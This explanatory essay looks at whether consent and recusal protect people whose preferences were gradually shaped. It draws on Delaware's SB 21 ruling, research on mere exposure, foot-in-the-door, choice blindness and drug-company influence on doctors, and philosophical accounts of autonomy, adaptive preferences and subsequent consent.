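Company law often uses disclosure and recusal together. Suppose a shareholder who controls a company wants to sell it a wind farm. She benefits from a high price and the other shareholders from a low one, and she can influence the directors who decide. Courts in Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, may require the defendants to prove that the price and the process were fair. This test, called entire fairness, is hard and expensive to meet.

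In *In re Match Group* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court confirmed that entire fairness review applied to a wide range of transactions with controlling shareholders. To avoid that review, a company needed approval from both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the unconnected shareholders. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) describes the concern that this and similar decisions caused among companies.

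The state legislature responded in March 2025 with Senate Bill 21, which created easier safe harbours (procedures that protect a transaction from challenge). For most transactions with a controlling shareholder, one of the two approvals is now enough. A committee of directors with no interest in the transaction can approve it in good faith once they know the material facts, which works like recusal because the controlling shareholder has no vote on the committee. Alternatively, a majority of the votes cast by unconnected shareholders can approve it, which works like informed consent. A controlling shareholder who wants to buy out the others and take the company private still needs both approvals.

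Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, soon challenged the law. According to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*, the company had bought assets from its controlling shareholder for $117 million. Rutledge argued that the legislature had unlawfully limited the powers of Delaware's Court of Chancery and taken away claims that shareholders already had. The law also covers transactions from before its enactment, unless a case about them was already under way or finished by 17 February 2025.

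On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld SB 21. It held that the safe harbours did not unconstitutionally remove the Court of Chancery's powers and that the law did not unconstitutionally eliminate existing claims (Reed Smith, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*). A company that follows the procedure therefore protects its directors and controlling shareholder from damages and from orders undoing the transaction (Skadden, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions*, 2026). The court decided whether the legislature could make this choice, not whether one approval protects shareholders as well as two.

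Delaware's new law also makes it harder to challenge a director's independence. If the board of a listed company has found that a director meets the stock exchange's independence rules, the law generally presumes that she has no interest in transactions she isn't a party to. A shareholder needs substantial and specific facts to overcome this presumption. A Delaware director can have a social or business connection with the controlling shareholder and still count as disinterested, whereas Lord Hoffmann's link to Amnesty was enough to disqualify him without any inquiry into its effect.

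Part of this difference makes sense. Directors have to make many business decisions together, and a company would struggle to find experienced people who had never worked with its controlling shareholder. If every acquaintance led to a lawsuit, shareholders would bear much of the cost. However, the controlling shareholder usually has the votes to elect the directors on the committee and to replace them later, so they may want to please her even after she has recused herself.

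### Influence before the withdrawal

A person can shape a decision before recusing herself from it. In Caperton, two West Virginia judges withdrew before one of the hearings. Benjamin, who was acting as chief justice, stayed on and chose their replacements. Even if he had then withdrawn too, he would already have picked part of the court.

*Williams v. Pennsylvania* (2016) concerned a judge's influence on his colleagues. As a prosecutor in the 1980s, Ronald Castille authorised his office to seek the death penalty against Terrance Williams. Nearly thirty years later, as chief justice of Pennsylvania, he joined a unanimous decision to reinstate the death sentence. The state argued that his vote hadn't mattered, since the others would have outvoted him. The United States Supreme Court disagreed, because judges deliberate together and a biased judge may have persuaded the rest. It sent the case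 back for a new hearing without him.

Castille had a connection to the case that Williams's lawyers could identify. Recusal rules don't cover a judge whose general outlook changed at a training course, because she has no specific interest to declare. They also work poorly when someone declares an interest but has already spent a long time discussing the subject with her colleagues.

Suppose a school governor's brother runs a coach company. For a year she tells the other governors about late buses and worn tyres at the school's current supplier, and gets them to discuss transport at their spring meeting. When they choose a new supplier, she declares her interest and leaves the room. The others vote for her brother's company because it has newer coaches, which they now sincerely believe the school needs. An appeal court can send a case to judges who have never discussed it, but the school has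 only one board of governors, and she has spent a year persuading its members.

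## How preferences are shaped gradually

The school governor who spent a year talking about buses could have influenced her colleagues in several ways. When she told them that the current supplier's tyres were worn, she changed a belief. If she got them to care more about new coaches and less about cost, she changed a preference. She could also have persuaded a cheaper company not to bid, which would have changed their options without changing what they believed or wanted.

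### Belief or preference?

It is hard to tell a change of belief from a change of preference because every choice depends on both. Suppose a governor thinks there is a probability p that a newer coach will prevent a breakdown this year, and that avoiding a breakdown is worth w pounds to him. He will pay up to p × w extra for the newer coach. That limit doubles if he comes to think a newer coach is twice as likely to prevent a breakdown, or if he comes to mind breakdowns twice as much. Anyone who sees only his vote can't tell whether his belief or his preference changed.

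In *Lasting False Beliefs and Their Behavioral Consequences*, researchers falsely suggested to 180 people that egg salad had made them ill as children. A significant minority came to believe it, and the researchers looked for effects on behaviour up to four months later. Someone who refuses an egg-salad sandwich after this may have stopped liking the taste, or may like it as much as ever but worry about getting sick. An adviser could help with the worry by telling her the truth, but losing the taste for egg salad isn't a mistake that anyone can correct. To find out which has happened, researchers could correct the belief and see whether the choice changes back, but most experiments record only a choice or a rating.

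### Repeated exposure

People tend to like things more after encountering them repeatedly, even if they learn nothing new about them. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. In *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968), Robert Zajonc showed students made-up characters that looked like Chinese writing, some once and others up to 25 times. He then told them that each character stood for an adjective and asked them to guess how good or bad its meaning was. The more often they had seen a character, the better they thought its meaning was.

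This effect has replicated well. Robert Bornstein combined 208 experiments in *Exposure and Affect* (1989) and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in liking. Alós-Ferrer and Granic also describe the effect as robust in *Does choice change preferences?* (2021), although they doubt a related claim about choice. Much of the evidence concerns things people had no prior opinion about, such as nonsense words and strangers' faces, so it is a weaker guide to what happens when someone starts with a firm dislike.

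The roofing salesman who called every other week for a year made about 26 visits, roughly the number of times Zajonc showed participants the most familiar characters. He also brought cake and talked about storms, so mere exposure would explain only part of his influence.

### Small requests before large ones

A person who has agreed to a small request may be more likely to agree to a large one later. Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser called this the foot-in-the-door technique in *Compliance Without Pressure* (1966). They asked householders in California to put a large, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign in their front gardens. Of those the researchers had not contacted before, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those whom a different caller had asked, about two weeks earlier, to display a tiny sign about safe driving.

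Later researchers have found much smaller effects. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that nobody has since obtained an effect as large as the original, and describes repeats of the original experiment in Poland and Ukraine. In 2003 the technique worked in Ukraine but not in Poland, and by 2013 people in general had become less willing to comply. *Does a "Foot-in-the-Door" Get You in or out?* (Fish and Kaplan, 1974) found no increase in compliance among 151 people. Its results suggested that a small, passive favour can even make people less willing to help again, perhaps because they feel they have done enough.

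The usual explanation is that people learn about themselves from what they do. A woman who agrees to display a small sign concludes that she is someone who supports road safety, and then acts accordingly. If this is right, the small request changes what she wants. Dolinski (2009) reported findings that he considered a serious challenge to this explanation.

The original experiment can't settle the question. Freedman and Fraser counted people whether or not they had agreed to the small request, according to Macmillan Learning's teaching blog. This avoided selecting an unusually willing group, but it makes it harder to tell whether agreeing mattered or the earlier visit alone was enough. The experiment also measured whether people agreed to the sign, not whether they wanted it. Some may have agreed out of embarrassment, like the woman who signed to get the salesman out of her kitchen.

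### Coming to like what one chose

In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm introduced an experiment in which people rate or rank items, choose between two of them, and then rate or rank them all again. The chosen item usually moves up and the rejected one moves down. For decades psychologists took this as evidence that choosing changes preferences. They thought people were reducing cognitive dissonance, as a buyer does when she looks for reasons her purchase was sensible.

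In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen showed that items would tend to rise in people's rankings after being chosen even if nobody's preferences changed. Suppose John ranks a poster seventh and a mug ninth, and then chooses the mug. Rankings are imprecise because people hurry and find it hard to compare similar things. His choice is evidence that he liked the mug more than his first ranking indicated, so the mug will probably rise when he ranks everything again. The experimenter will record the rise as an effect of choosing, though John may have preferred the mug all along.

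Chen and Risen proved this mathematically, assuming only that people's rankings and choices partly reflect their preferences and that the rankings contain some error. They then measured how people's rankings changed before they chose. The items people later chose had already risen relative to those they later rejected, and the choice could not have caused that change.

Other researchers then redesigned the experiment to remove this problem. *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them* (Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman, 2021) combined 43 of the improved studies, with 2,191 participants. Choosing shifted preferences by 0.40 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49), and the researchers saw no sign that unpublished failures explained the result. The criticism was correct about the old method, but the effect appears to be real and moderate in size. The experiments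 in *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* found a similar effect in infants who could not yet talk, which makes it less likely that the effect depends on people justifying their choices to themselves in elaborate ways.

Alós-Ferrer and Granic looked for the effect in choices about money. Each participant first chose between a target lottery and one that was plainly better or plainly worse. The researchers randomly assigned the better or worse alternative, so they controlled whether people chose or rejected the target without deceiving them. Participants then chose between the target and a new lottery, and repeated this process for eight targets. In the main sample of 586 people, those who had earlier chosen the targets picked them an average of 6.05 times out of eight, and those who had rejected them picked them 6.02 times.

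This result doesn't contradict the meta-analysis, because choosing the obviously better lottery involves no sacrifice that a person would need to justify. The lotteries also had exact prizes and probabilities, which gave people little reason to change how they valued them. Many important decisions, such as choosing a career or a care home, require people to give up real advantages without being sure what either option is worth.

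### Defending answers one never gave

People can also come to hold a view because they think they already hold it. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018), Swedish students marked on a tablet how far they agreed with 12 political proposals, such as returning control of schools from local councils to the state. An experimenter then went through four of the answers with each student. The tablet had secretly moved two of them to the other side of the scale, so a student who had opposed a proposal now seemed to have supported it. Students could correct any answer that looked wrong.

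The first experiment had 140 participants, who accepted 52% of the reversed answers as their own. The second had 232, who accepted 50%. Strandberg and colleagues asked for the students' opinions again a few minutes later and about a week later. After a week, 41% of the accepted answers in the first experiment and 47% in the second were still on the opposite side of the scale from the student's original view. Only 12% and 17% of the answers that the tablet had not reversed had moved to the opposite side.

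Half of the students also had to explain each answer, so some gave reasons for opinions they had never expressed. The table shows average shifts towards the false answer on a 100-point scale. The first two rows combine both experiments.

| Answers | After a few minutes | After a week |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted reversals, no reasons given | 20 points | 10 points |
| Accepted reversals, reasons given | 30 points | 20 points |
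| All reversals compared with unaltered answers, experiment 1 | 13 points | 5 points |
| All reversals compared with unaltered answers, experiment 2 | 12 points | 7 points |

The last two rows give the safer estimates of the trick's effect. The tablet chose at random which answers to reverse, but students tended to accept reversals of views they had held with less confidence, and such views may be easier to change anyway. Chen and Risen found a similar problem in the older experiments on choice.

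The same caution applies to the effect of giving reasons. The effect was clear among reversals that students accepted, but it was not statistically significant in either experiment when Strandberg and colleagues also included the reversals that students corrected. Among students who accepted a reversal, those who talked for longer didn't shift noticeably more.

If the shifts in accepted answers faded exponentially, their half-life would be about a week for students who gave no reasons and about 11 days for those who did. In both groups, more than half of the shift would remain after a three-day cooling-off period. These figures are rough because two measurements can't show whether the shift would have disappeared or settled at a lower level.

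The basic trick has replicated well, but lasting change has less support from replications. The second experiment repeated the first with a larger group, though the same laboratory ran both. In *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm*, 118 people corrected 58% of reversed political answers and accepted the rest. Strandberg and colleagues cite an experiment by other researchers in which false feedback about choices between faces changed people's preferences at first but had no effect a week later.

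### Adjusting to what is available

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting their wants to the options they have. A more serious case is Pettigrew's host, who stopped wanting things for himself after his family punished him for wanting them.

Daniel Gilbert and Jane Ebert tested a mild version of this process in *Decisions and Revisions* (2002). Photography students made two prints and could keep only one. Some had a few days to swap it for the other, while the rest had to make a final choice. The students who couldn't swap came to like their prints more. They had not expected this, and in a related study about two-thirds of students preferred being able to change their minds.

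This may affect cooling-off periods. A buyer who can still return a set of knives has a reason to keep asking whether she likes them. Once the deadline passes, she may settle into liking them, so her later satisfaction would be poor evidence that she was right to keep them.

There is less evidence that people adjust their preferences to the options they have than that repeated exposure or choice changes preferences. A study of photographs also can't show how much people adapt to many years of poverty or life with a controlling family. Researchers can't ethically assign people to such conditions, and people who live in them differ from others in many ways besides their options.

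### Judges at an economics course

Experiments usually measure the effect of a single attempt to change a preference that matters little to the person. Field studies can follow experienced professionals for years, though causes are harder to establish. In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) studied American federal judges who attended a two-week economics course between 1976 and 1998. Businesses and conservative foundations paid for much of the course, and the organisers covered the judges' stay at a beachside hotel. By 1990, about 40% of federal judges had attended, including many appointed by Democratic presidents.

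Ash and colleagues compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of judges on the same court who attended at other times. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges on the same court in the same year should have received similar cases. The course was often full and admitted judges in the order they applied, which made it harder for them to choose exactly when they attended. Judges who never attended were a poor comparison group because their decisions were already following a different trend.

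After the course, appeal judges used more economic language in their opinions and became about 16 percentage points more likely to vote against federal labour and environmental agencies. Trial judges became about 6 points more likely to send a convicted defendant to prison. The increase was smaller and not statistically significant for drug crimes, which some of the course's teachers regarded as victimless.

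The main alternative explanation is that some judges were already changing their minds and signed up for that reason. In several analyses, votes on the agencies had begun to shift in the three years before the course. When Ash and colleagues allowed each judge a separate trend over time, this earlier shift disappeared and the effect of the course remained. They still don't rule out that some judges chose when to attend because their views were changing. An earlier version, *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2022), also reported more lenient antitrust decisions, but the later version describes that evidence as mixed because it comes from few cases.

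Even if the course started the change, the lectures may not have caused all of it. The organisers kept sending the judges material and inviting them to events. Republican appointees who had attended were more likely to join the Federalist Society, a conservative legal network, and some judges may have hired clerks with similar views. The course may therefore have been the start of a longer process. The method can measure the course's effect reliably only for the first few years, because the comparison judges eventually took the course too.

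It is also unclear whether the judges' beliefs or their preferences changed. The course taught them how legal rules affect people's behaviour and encouraged them to treat economic efficiency as a goal. A judge who later votes against an environmental agency may have learned that a regulation costs more than she thought, or she may now give more weight to cost. In either case, she could sincerely defend her ruling.

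### Doctors and drug companies

Drug companies influence doctors through meals, visits, free samples and paid travel. Meals are the most interesting here because each one is so small. In *Pharmaceutical Industry–Sponsored Meals and Physician Prescribing Patterns for Medicare Beneficiaries* (2016), Colette DeJong and colleagues found that American doctors who had accepted a single promotional meal, usually worth less than $20, prescribed the promoted drug more often than doctors who had accepted none. Their odds of choosing it over its rivals were 18% higher for a cholesterol drug and more than twice as high for an antidepressant.

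Other evidence on meals is less consistent. *Association between physicians' interaction with pharmaceutical companies and their clinical practices*, a systematic review, includes a survey in which obstetricians and gynaecologists who more often ate industry-funded food relied more on sales representatives for information about new drugs. But another review, *Interactions between physicians and the pharmaceutical industry generally and sales representatives specifically*, found no significant link between industry lunches or dinners and doctors' requests for hospitals to stock the company's drug.

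Larger benefits show a similar pattern. *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications* covered 667,278 American doctors and found that those who had received any industry payment were more likely to prescribe expensive drugs of uncertain benefit. The link was stronger when the payment came from the drug's manufacturer.

These studies compare doctors who accepted something from companies with doctors who didn't, and companies have good reason to court doctors who already prescribe a lot. *Association between industry payments and prescriptions of long-acting insulin* matched 102,590 doctors on characteristics that predict who receives payments. Doctors paid in 2016 had about 58 more insulin claims in 2017 than unpaid doctors. Their claims had grown by only 2.4 more than those of unpaid doctors since 2016, so most of the gap already existed that year.

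The 58 probably overstates the effect of the payments, since some of those doctors may have been heavy prescribers before any company approached them. But 2.4 could be too low, because if companies had been buying these doctors lunch for years, much of the influence would already have shown up in their 2016 prescriptions.

Studies that follow the same doctors before and after an event are more convincing. The second review describes one in which doctors prescribed two of a company's drugs about three times as often after attending an all-expenses-paid symposium at a tourist destination. The doctors insisted the trip had made no difference. They may have learned something useful there, felt they owed the company a favour, or come to think of its drugs first.

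Free samples can influence prescribing by changing a doctor's options. In a survey included in the first review, clinicians who had samples available were much less likely to choose the drug that guidelines recommended in two hypothetical cases, although the two groups may have differed in other ways too. A doctor may still think the recommended drug is better and hand over the sample because it is in the cupboard. But if she does this every week, she may come to prefer the sampled drug because it is familiar.

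### A model of drift

A simple model shows how small influences can add up. Let v₀ be a person's valuation of something before anyone tries to change it, and let g be the level that the influencer wants. In each period, such as a week, her valuation closes a fixed share k of the remaining gap:

next valuation = current valuation + k × (g − current valuation)

After n periods her valuation is

g − (g − v₀) × (1 − k)^n

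The gap shrinks by the same proportion each period, so the steps get smaller as she approaches g. When k is small, it takes about 0.69/k periods to close half the gap. A smaller k slows the process but doesn't change where it ends.

Suppose she notices a change in her valuation only if it exceeds s within one period. Her largest step is the first, k × (g − v₀). If that is smaller than s, she notices none of the steps, yet over time her valuation moves almost all the way from v₀ to g. She could detect the change by comparing her present valuation with her original one, but people rarely keep a record of what they used to want.

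The model assumes that nothing pulls her back. In the Swedish experiments, part of the shift had faded after a week. If her valuation also returns a share f of the way towards v₀ in each period, she no longer reaches g. Her valuation settles where the two pulls balance, after covering this fraction of the distance:

k / (k + f)

An influence that fades as fast as it builds up therefore still moves her halfway, as long as it continues. When it stops, she drifts back, and a cooling-off period relies on this. A seller who keeps visiting prevents her from drifting back.

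None of the experiments or field studies described here measured k over many periods, so the model shows what could happen, not how often it does. Real people also get bored, change their minds for other reasons, and resist when they suspect someone is trying to influence them. They usually hear from several people who want different things, so a daughter's weekly visits may cancel out much of a salesman's influence.

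Parents, teachers and friends use the same processes. A piano teacher plays a piece until her pupil likes it, asks for five minutes of practice before asking for an hour, and lets him choose between two sonatas so that he will feel attached to the one he picks. At fifteen he may love music that bored him at eight, without being able to say when that changed. Few people would think she had wronged him, so gradualness alone does not make an influence wrong.

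## Whether consent counts when the preference behind it was shaped

If gradual influence isn't wrong in itself, something else must explain why the roofing salesman seems to wrong his customer while the piano teacher does not wrong his pupil. Many philosophers start with Aesop's fox, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach. Suppose a farmer asks the fox whether he would mind a fence around the vine, and the fox truthfully says he wouldn't, because the grapes are sour. If consent only has to be sincere, the fox's answer gives the farmer permission to build the fence.

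In the title chapter of *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) uses the fable of the fox and the grapes against utilitarians who judge a society by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, the fox loses nothing when someone keeps the grapes from him, because he thinks they are sour. Elster replies that the fox thinks this only because he is convinced he will never eat them, so his opinion can't justify keeping them from him.

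Richard Holton, in his preface to a later edition of Elster's book, explains two problems that adaptive wants create for the utilitarian. First, if people's wants adapted to any circumstances, every arrangement would satisfy them, and a rule to satisfy their wants would give no guidance. Second, the fox in the fable would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them.

The fox in the fable is wrong about how the grapes taste, and someone could correct him by giving him one to try. Holton points out that the fox might instead have stopped wanting grapes without believing anything false about them. The woman who rang the roofer is closer to this second fox, because nobody can show her that she is mistaken.

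### Elster's appeal to autonomy

Elster argued that adaptive preferences lack autonomy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), autonomous people govern themselves, but this does not guarantee them more or better options, so a person with few options can still be autonomous. Elster objects to how the fox stopped wanting the grapes, not to the fact that it couldn't reach them.

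Jon Elster contrasted the fox in the sour grapes fable with people who deliberately change their wants to fit their circumstances, which he called character planning. A Stoic who can't afford wine might train himself to enjoy water. Both end up content with what they can get, but the Stoic chose to change, while the fox's wish changed without his knowledge.

Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, agrees that adaptation undermines autonomy but thinks Elster never explained why. Elster treated autonomy as whatever remains after removing the desires that faulty processes produced, which is circular because we need to know what autonomy is before we can say which processes are faulty. The fault can't just be that the fox in Elster's sour grapes example didn't notice the change. People don't decide to get hungry or sleepy either, and nobody thinks this makes them less autonomous.

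### Whether she endorses the wish now

Structural theories of autonomy concern how a person's present desires fit together. Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, such as wanting a drug, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. An unwilling addict craves the drug but wishes the craving did not move him. A willing addict is happy with his craving and would do whatever he could to get it back if it faded, as Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Frankfurt's Theory* explains.

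Gerald Dworkin made this kind of reflection the core of autonomy. In a definition Colburn quotes, he called autonomy a capacity to reflect critically on one's first-order desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order preferences and values.

Structural theories work well for desires that a person disowns. If a gambler begs a casino to bar him, the manager can't fairly answer that he must want to gamble because he keeps coming back. The woman who rang the roofer is different. She wants the roof and is glad that she wants it, because she sees it as a sign that she is still coping. This is a problem for structural theories because the salesman gave her that attitude too.

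The philosopher Marilyn Friedman used a similar case against Dworkin. A wife raised to obey her husband doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wishes she didn't feel so disobedient. Dworkin's theory favours her wish to be obedient because it is the higher-order one. Friedman thinks the wife may be more autonomous if she acts on her reluctance and questions her ideal of obedience, because the reluctance may be the one attitude her upbringing failed to change.

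A third level of desires would not help, since whoever shaped the second level could shape the third. Colburn also asks why higher-order attitudes should have any authority. A defender of structural theories can reply that people can only judge by the values they have now. This is a good reason to respect people's wishes in everyday life. But it gives us no way to distinguish a value that someone reached by thinking from one that another person implanted.

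Dworkin saw this difficulty and added a requirement of procedural independence. It excludes influences that subvert a person's ability to reflect, such as hypnotic suggestion, and allows those that improve it. Because this requirement concerns how the person came to her values, Dworkin's theory is partly historical.

### How the wish arose

In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele imagined two academics who come to hold the same values in different ways. Ann works very hard because she has thought about her life and decided that philosophy matters most to her. Beth is just as talented but cares about other things as well. Their dean wants more work from Beth, so he hires brainwashers who secretly give her Ann's values. Beth now works as hard as Ann and fully approves when she reflects on it. If the dean asked her to take on more work, she would sincerely agree.

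A purely structural theory can't distinguish between the two women, because their desires now have the same structure. Most people who hear the case think that Ann governs her own life and Beth, at least at first, does not. If they are right, whether a person governs her own life depends partly on her history.

John Christman proposed a historical test in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), based on whether the person resisted the process that produced her desire, or would have resisted if she had paid attention to it. The result counts only if nothing was interfering with her ability to reflect.

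One objection is that nobody chooses her upbringing, so a test that required people to choose the sources of their values would leave no one autonomous. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* accepts that social and cultural factors deeply influence everyone, and requires only that a person be able to assess her values critically. Mele similarly answers that Ann's upbringing influenced her but left her able to examine and revise her values, whereas the brainwashers bypassed Beth's ability to do so.

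Gradual shaping is harder to judge than brainwashing because the person can think the whole time. The woman who ordered the roof had two weeks to reflect after each of the salesman's 26 or so visits. Suppose she would have paid £4,000 for a new roof at the start and £10,000 at the end, so that each visit added about £230. She might not have minded if someone had shown her the effect of one visit, but she might have stopped seeing him if someone had shown her the effect of the whole year in advance.

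Christman's test therefore gives different results depending on whether she considers one visit or the whole year of visits. Considering the whole year seems right, because her order depends on the total change rather than any single step.

It also matters when she considers this. At the start, she might have objected to a year of such visits. By the end, she may regard the salesman as a friend who helped her make a sensible choice, so the visits have changed her opinion of the visits themselves as well as of roofs. Relying on her earlier opinion avoids this problem but creates another. At eight, the piano pupil might have objected to years of practice, and few people think his objection should settle the matter.

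Colburn calls an influence covert if it explains a person's commitment only as long as she doesn't know about it. This test does not rely on either self's approval. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and the audience comes out wanting some. If they learn about the adverts, they may find other reasons to want ice cream or be left with a craving they would rather not have. In both cases, the adverts alone no longer explain a wish they sincerely hold.

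The fox fits this account because he could not keep believing that the grapes are sour once he realised that his only reason for thinking so is that they are out of reach. A Stoic who trains himself to enjoy water knows what he is doing, so his new taste was not formed covertly.

The test of whether a preference survives learning where it came from has two weaknesses. Some influences work even in full view, and a customer might cheerfully admit that the salesman wanted a sale and talked her round. People are also good at finding reasons afterward, like the Swedish students who defended political answers they had never given. If the customer learns about an influence and then lists her own reasons for the purchase, she may be inventing them. A preference that collapses when she learns its origin was probably a poor basis for consent, but its survival would be only weak evidence that her consent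 was sound.

### Approval after the event

Another approach lets the person decide later whether what someone did to her was acceptable. Philosophers developed it to defend paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. In *Paternalism*, Dworkin described a parent's restrictions as a "wager by the parent on the child's subsequent recognition" of the restrictions' wisdom, and called this future-oriented consent.

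Carter (1977) applied the idea to adults in *Justifying Paternalism*. Van De Veer (1979) lists Carter's conditions in *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent*. The person must have agreed beforehand, agree afterwards, or be ready to agree if asked or given a relevant piece of information. John Stuart Mill's example of the unsafe bridge fits these conditions well. An officer who has no time to shout a warning grabs a man about to step onto the bridge. Once the man learns about the danger, he will almost certainly not mind.

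Van De Veer found it mysterious that consent on Tuesday could remove a right that the man still had on Monday. He also objected that the man might die in an accident before consenting, so the morality of the rescue would depend on luck.

Chwang (2009), in *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, answers that luck affects ordinary consent too. A surgeon may have good reason to believe that her patient agreed to an operation when someone has faked the evidence. Whether we judge people by the facts or by what they could reasonably expect, Chwang thinks we should apply the same standard to consent given before the event and consent given after it.

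He makes this less mysterious by treating consent as not minding something, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation. People can give up that claim afterwards, but doing so is different from being grateful. Suppose a prankster throws a traveller's bag into a river, and neither of them knows that a poisonous scorpion has just crawled into it. The traveller can be glad that it happened and still demand a new bag. Similarly, the woman may be delighted with her roof and still object to how the salesman got the order.

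Chwang also considers a man who has sex with a woman despite her refusal because he expects her not to mind later. This is rape, and her later attitude has no bearing on whether he should proceed. Chwang's main explanation is that sex needs special rules, under which a refusal at the time outweighs consent given before or after. But the rule seems to apply beyond sex. A surgeon may not operate on a competent patient who refuses, even if she is sure he will approve later. Later approval is a more convincing justification when the person had no chance to refuse, as on the bridge.

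Some philosophers doubt that these arguments rest on consent. According to The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, the officer was right to grab the man even if the man later condemns it, provided nobody knew beforehand that he would. His complaint only makes it wrong to interfere again. Pope (2005) argues in *Monstrous Impersonation* that even the best consent-based defences of hard paternalism, which overrides even informed and voluntary choices, depend on an appeal to the person's good. If he is right, it would be more honest to weigh that good openly against the person's loss of liberty than to claim that she agreed.

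### Approval that the intervention produced

In her master's thesis, *A justification of paternalism* (1974), Carter refused to count consent that someone gained by "warping" the person's preferences. Chwang's example of a mad scientist shows why Carter needed this exception. The scientist brainwashes bystanders so that they will later consent to whatever he did to them. If their consent counted, he could justify doing anything to anyone as long as he also brainwashed them.

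Such approval is not evidence that the intervention helped. Suppose 90% of people approve after a helpful intervention and 30% approve after a harmful one. A person's approval is then three times as likely if the intervention helped her, so it is some evidence that it did. If the intervention itself makes everyone approve, both figures are 100% and her approval is no evidence either way. Her approval also doesn't waive her complaint, because the scientist in effect produced it himself.

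But the exception can't cover every case in which an intervention causes the person to approve of it, because ordinary parents also teach children the values by which the children later judge them. Chwang thinks that a brainwashed adult's earlier opinion should count for more than her later one, but a young child may have had no earlier opinion. For such cases he looks at whether the approval came about by bypassing the person's reason, as it does in brainwashing but not in a good education. He admits that he leaves this distinction vague.

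The distinction is hardest to apply when the shaping also improved the person. Suppose a man who drinks heavily refuses treatment, and his sister gets a court to send him to a clinic. After a year without alcohol, he tells her that he doesn't mind what she did. The treatment helped produce this approval, so it wouldn't count under a strict version of Carter's exception. That would leave only the refusal he gave while drinking, which seems less trustworthy.

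The man's report that he now sees clearly doesn't show that the clinic restored his judgment rather than implanting a conclusion, because a cult leader's recruits report the same thing. To tell the two cases apart, we need a standard of good judgment that comes from neither the clinic nor the cult. We could ask whether the man can now follow an argument, remember what he has promised and notice evidence against his own opinion. He could do all of these things and still disapprove of the clinic.

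It also helps to know what other people concluded after the same process. Some former piano pupils think their lessons wasted their childhood, and some patients leave a clinic sober and angry about how it treated them. Approval of a process means more when people who go through it can still end up with a low opinion of it. It is suspicious when a group's only critics are people who have left it, but unanimous approval doesn't prove manipulation, since nearly everyone an officer pulls off an unsafe bridge will be pleased.

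### Adapting to hardship

People can adapt their preferences to poverty or to the customs of their society even if no one set out to change what they want, just as the fox in the fable of the sour grapes adapted to a vine that nobody had put out of his reach. *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* (2010) distinguishes Elster's complaint that such preferences are not autonomous from an objection by Martha Nussbaum and Amartya Sen. Nussbaum and Sen are concerned partly with people who report more wellbeing than their circumstances warrant, as LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains.

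In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum described malnourished women in an Indian village with no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme encouraged them to see their situation differently. A government that gave people only what they asked for would give the least to those who had learned to ask for little. Nussbaum would therefore judge a society by what its members are able to do and be, such as whether they can live in good health. People may choose not to use these abilities; for example, someone with plenty of food may still fast.

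Defenders of adaptive preferences reply that nearly everyone has them. Suppose a young dancer injures her knee, gives up hope of a stage career and takes a teaching job. Ten years later she loves teaching and would not go back. She came to prefer it because her first choice became impossible, but she can explain what is good about teaching and is glad she found it. On this view, an adaptive preference is sound if the person approves of it on reflection. This seems right about the dancer, but the view has the same problem as structural theories, because the wife in Friedman's example would also approve of her wish to obey.

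Discounting shaped preferences is also dangerous, because observers who can dismiss a sincere wish as a product of circumstances can dismiss any wish they dislike. A man who lost his sight at forty may say that his life is as good as it was before. His sighted doctor may put this down to adaptation, but only the man has lived both with and without sight. Outsiders can also mistake a sensible choice for a distorted preference. A woman who stays with a husband she dislikes because she would otherwise lose her children may know exactly what she wants and how little of it she can get.

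Serene Khader tried to avoid this danger in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011). She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive only if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and we would expect the person to change it after examining it and living in better conditions. Khader does not conclude that such a person lacks autonomy, and she wants aid workers to deliberate with people instead of deciding for them.

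Her third condition is a prediction that someone could test by improving the person's circumstances and seeing what they then want. The result would still need interpreting, because a woman who changes her mind after a year with an aid project may have discovered what she really values or may have adapted to the aid workers. The dispute leaves good reason to doubt some sincere wishes, but no outsider can judge them from a neutral position.

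### Overriding a wish and profiting from it

The danger of overriding people is smaller if we distinguish between blocking a wish and refusing to let the person who shaped it profit from it. The woman's daughter would block the wish if she cancelled the order and kept her mother away from roofers. A court that refused to let the salesman keep his profit would leave the mother free to get a new roof. She could call another roofer who had never met her, and he could take the order with a clear conscience.

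The same wish can therefore support the other roofer's claim to have her consent but not the salesman's, because the salesman created her sincere wish so that he could rely on it. Lord Justice Bowen made a similar distinction when he objected to Miss Allcard's gifts to her superior but not to religious giving in general.

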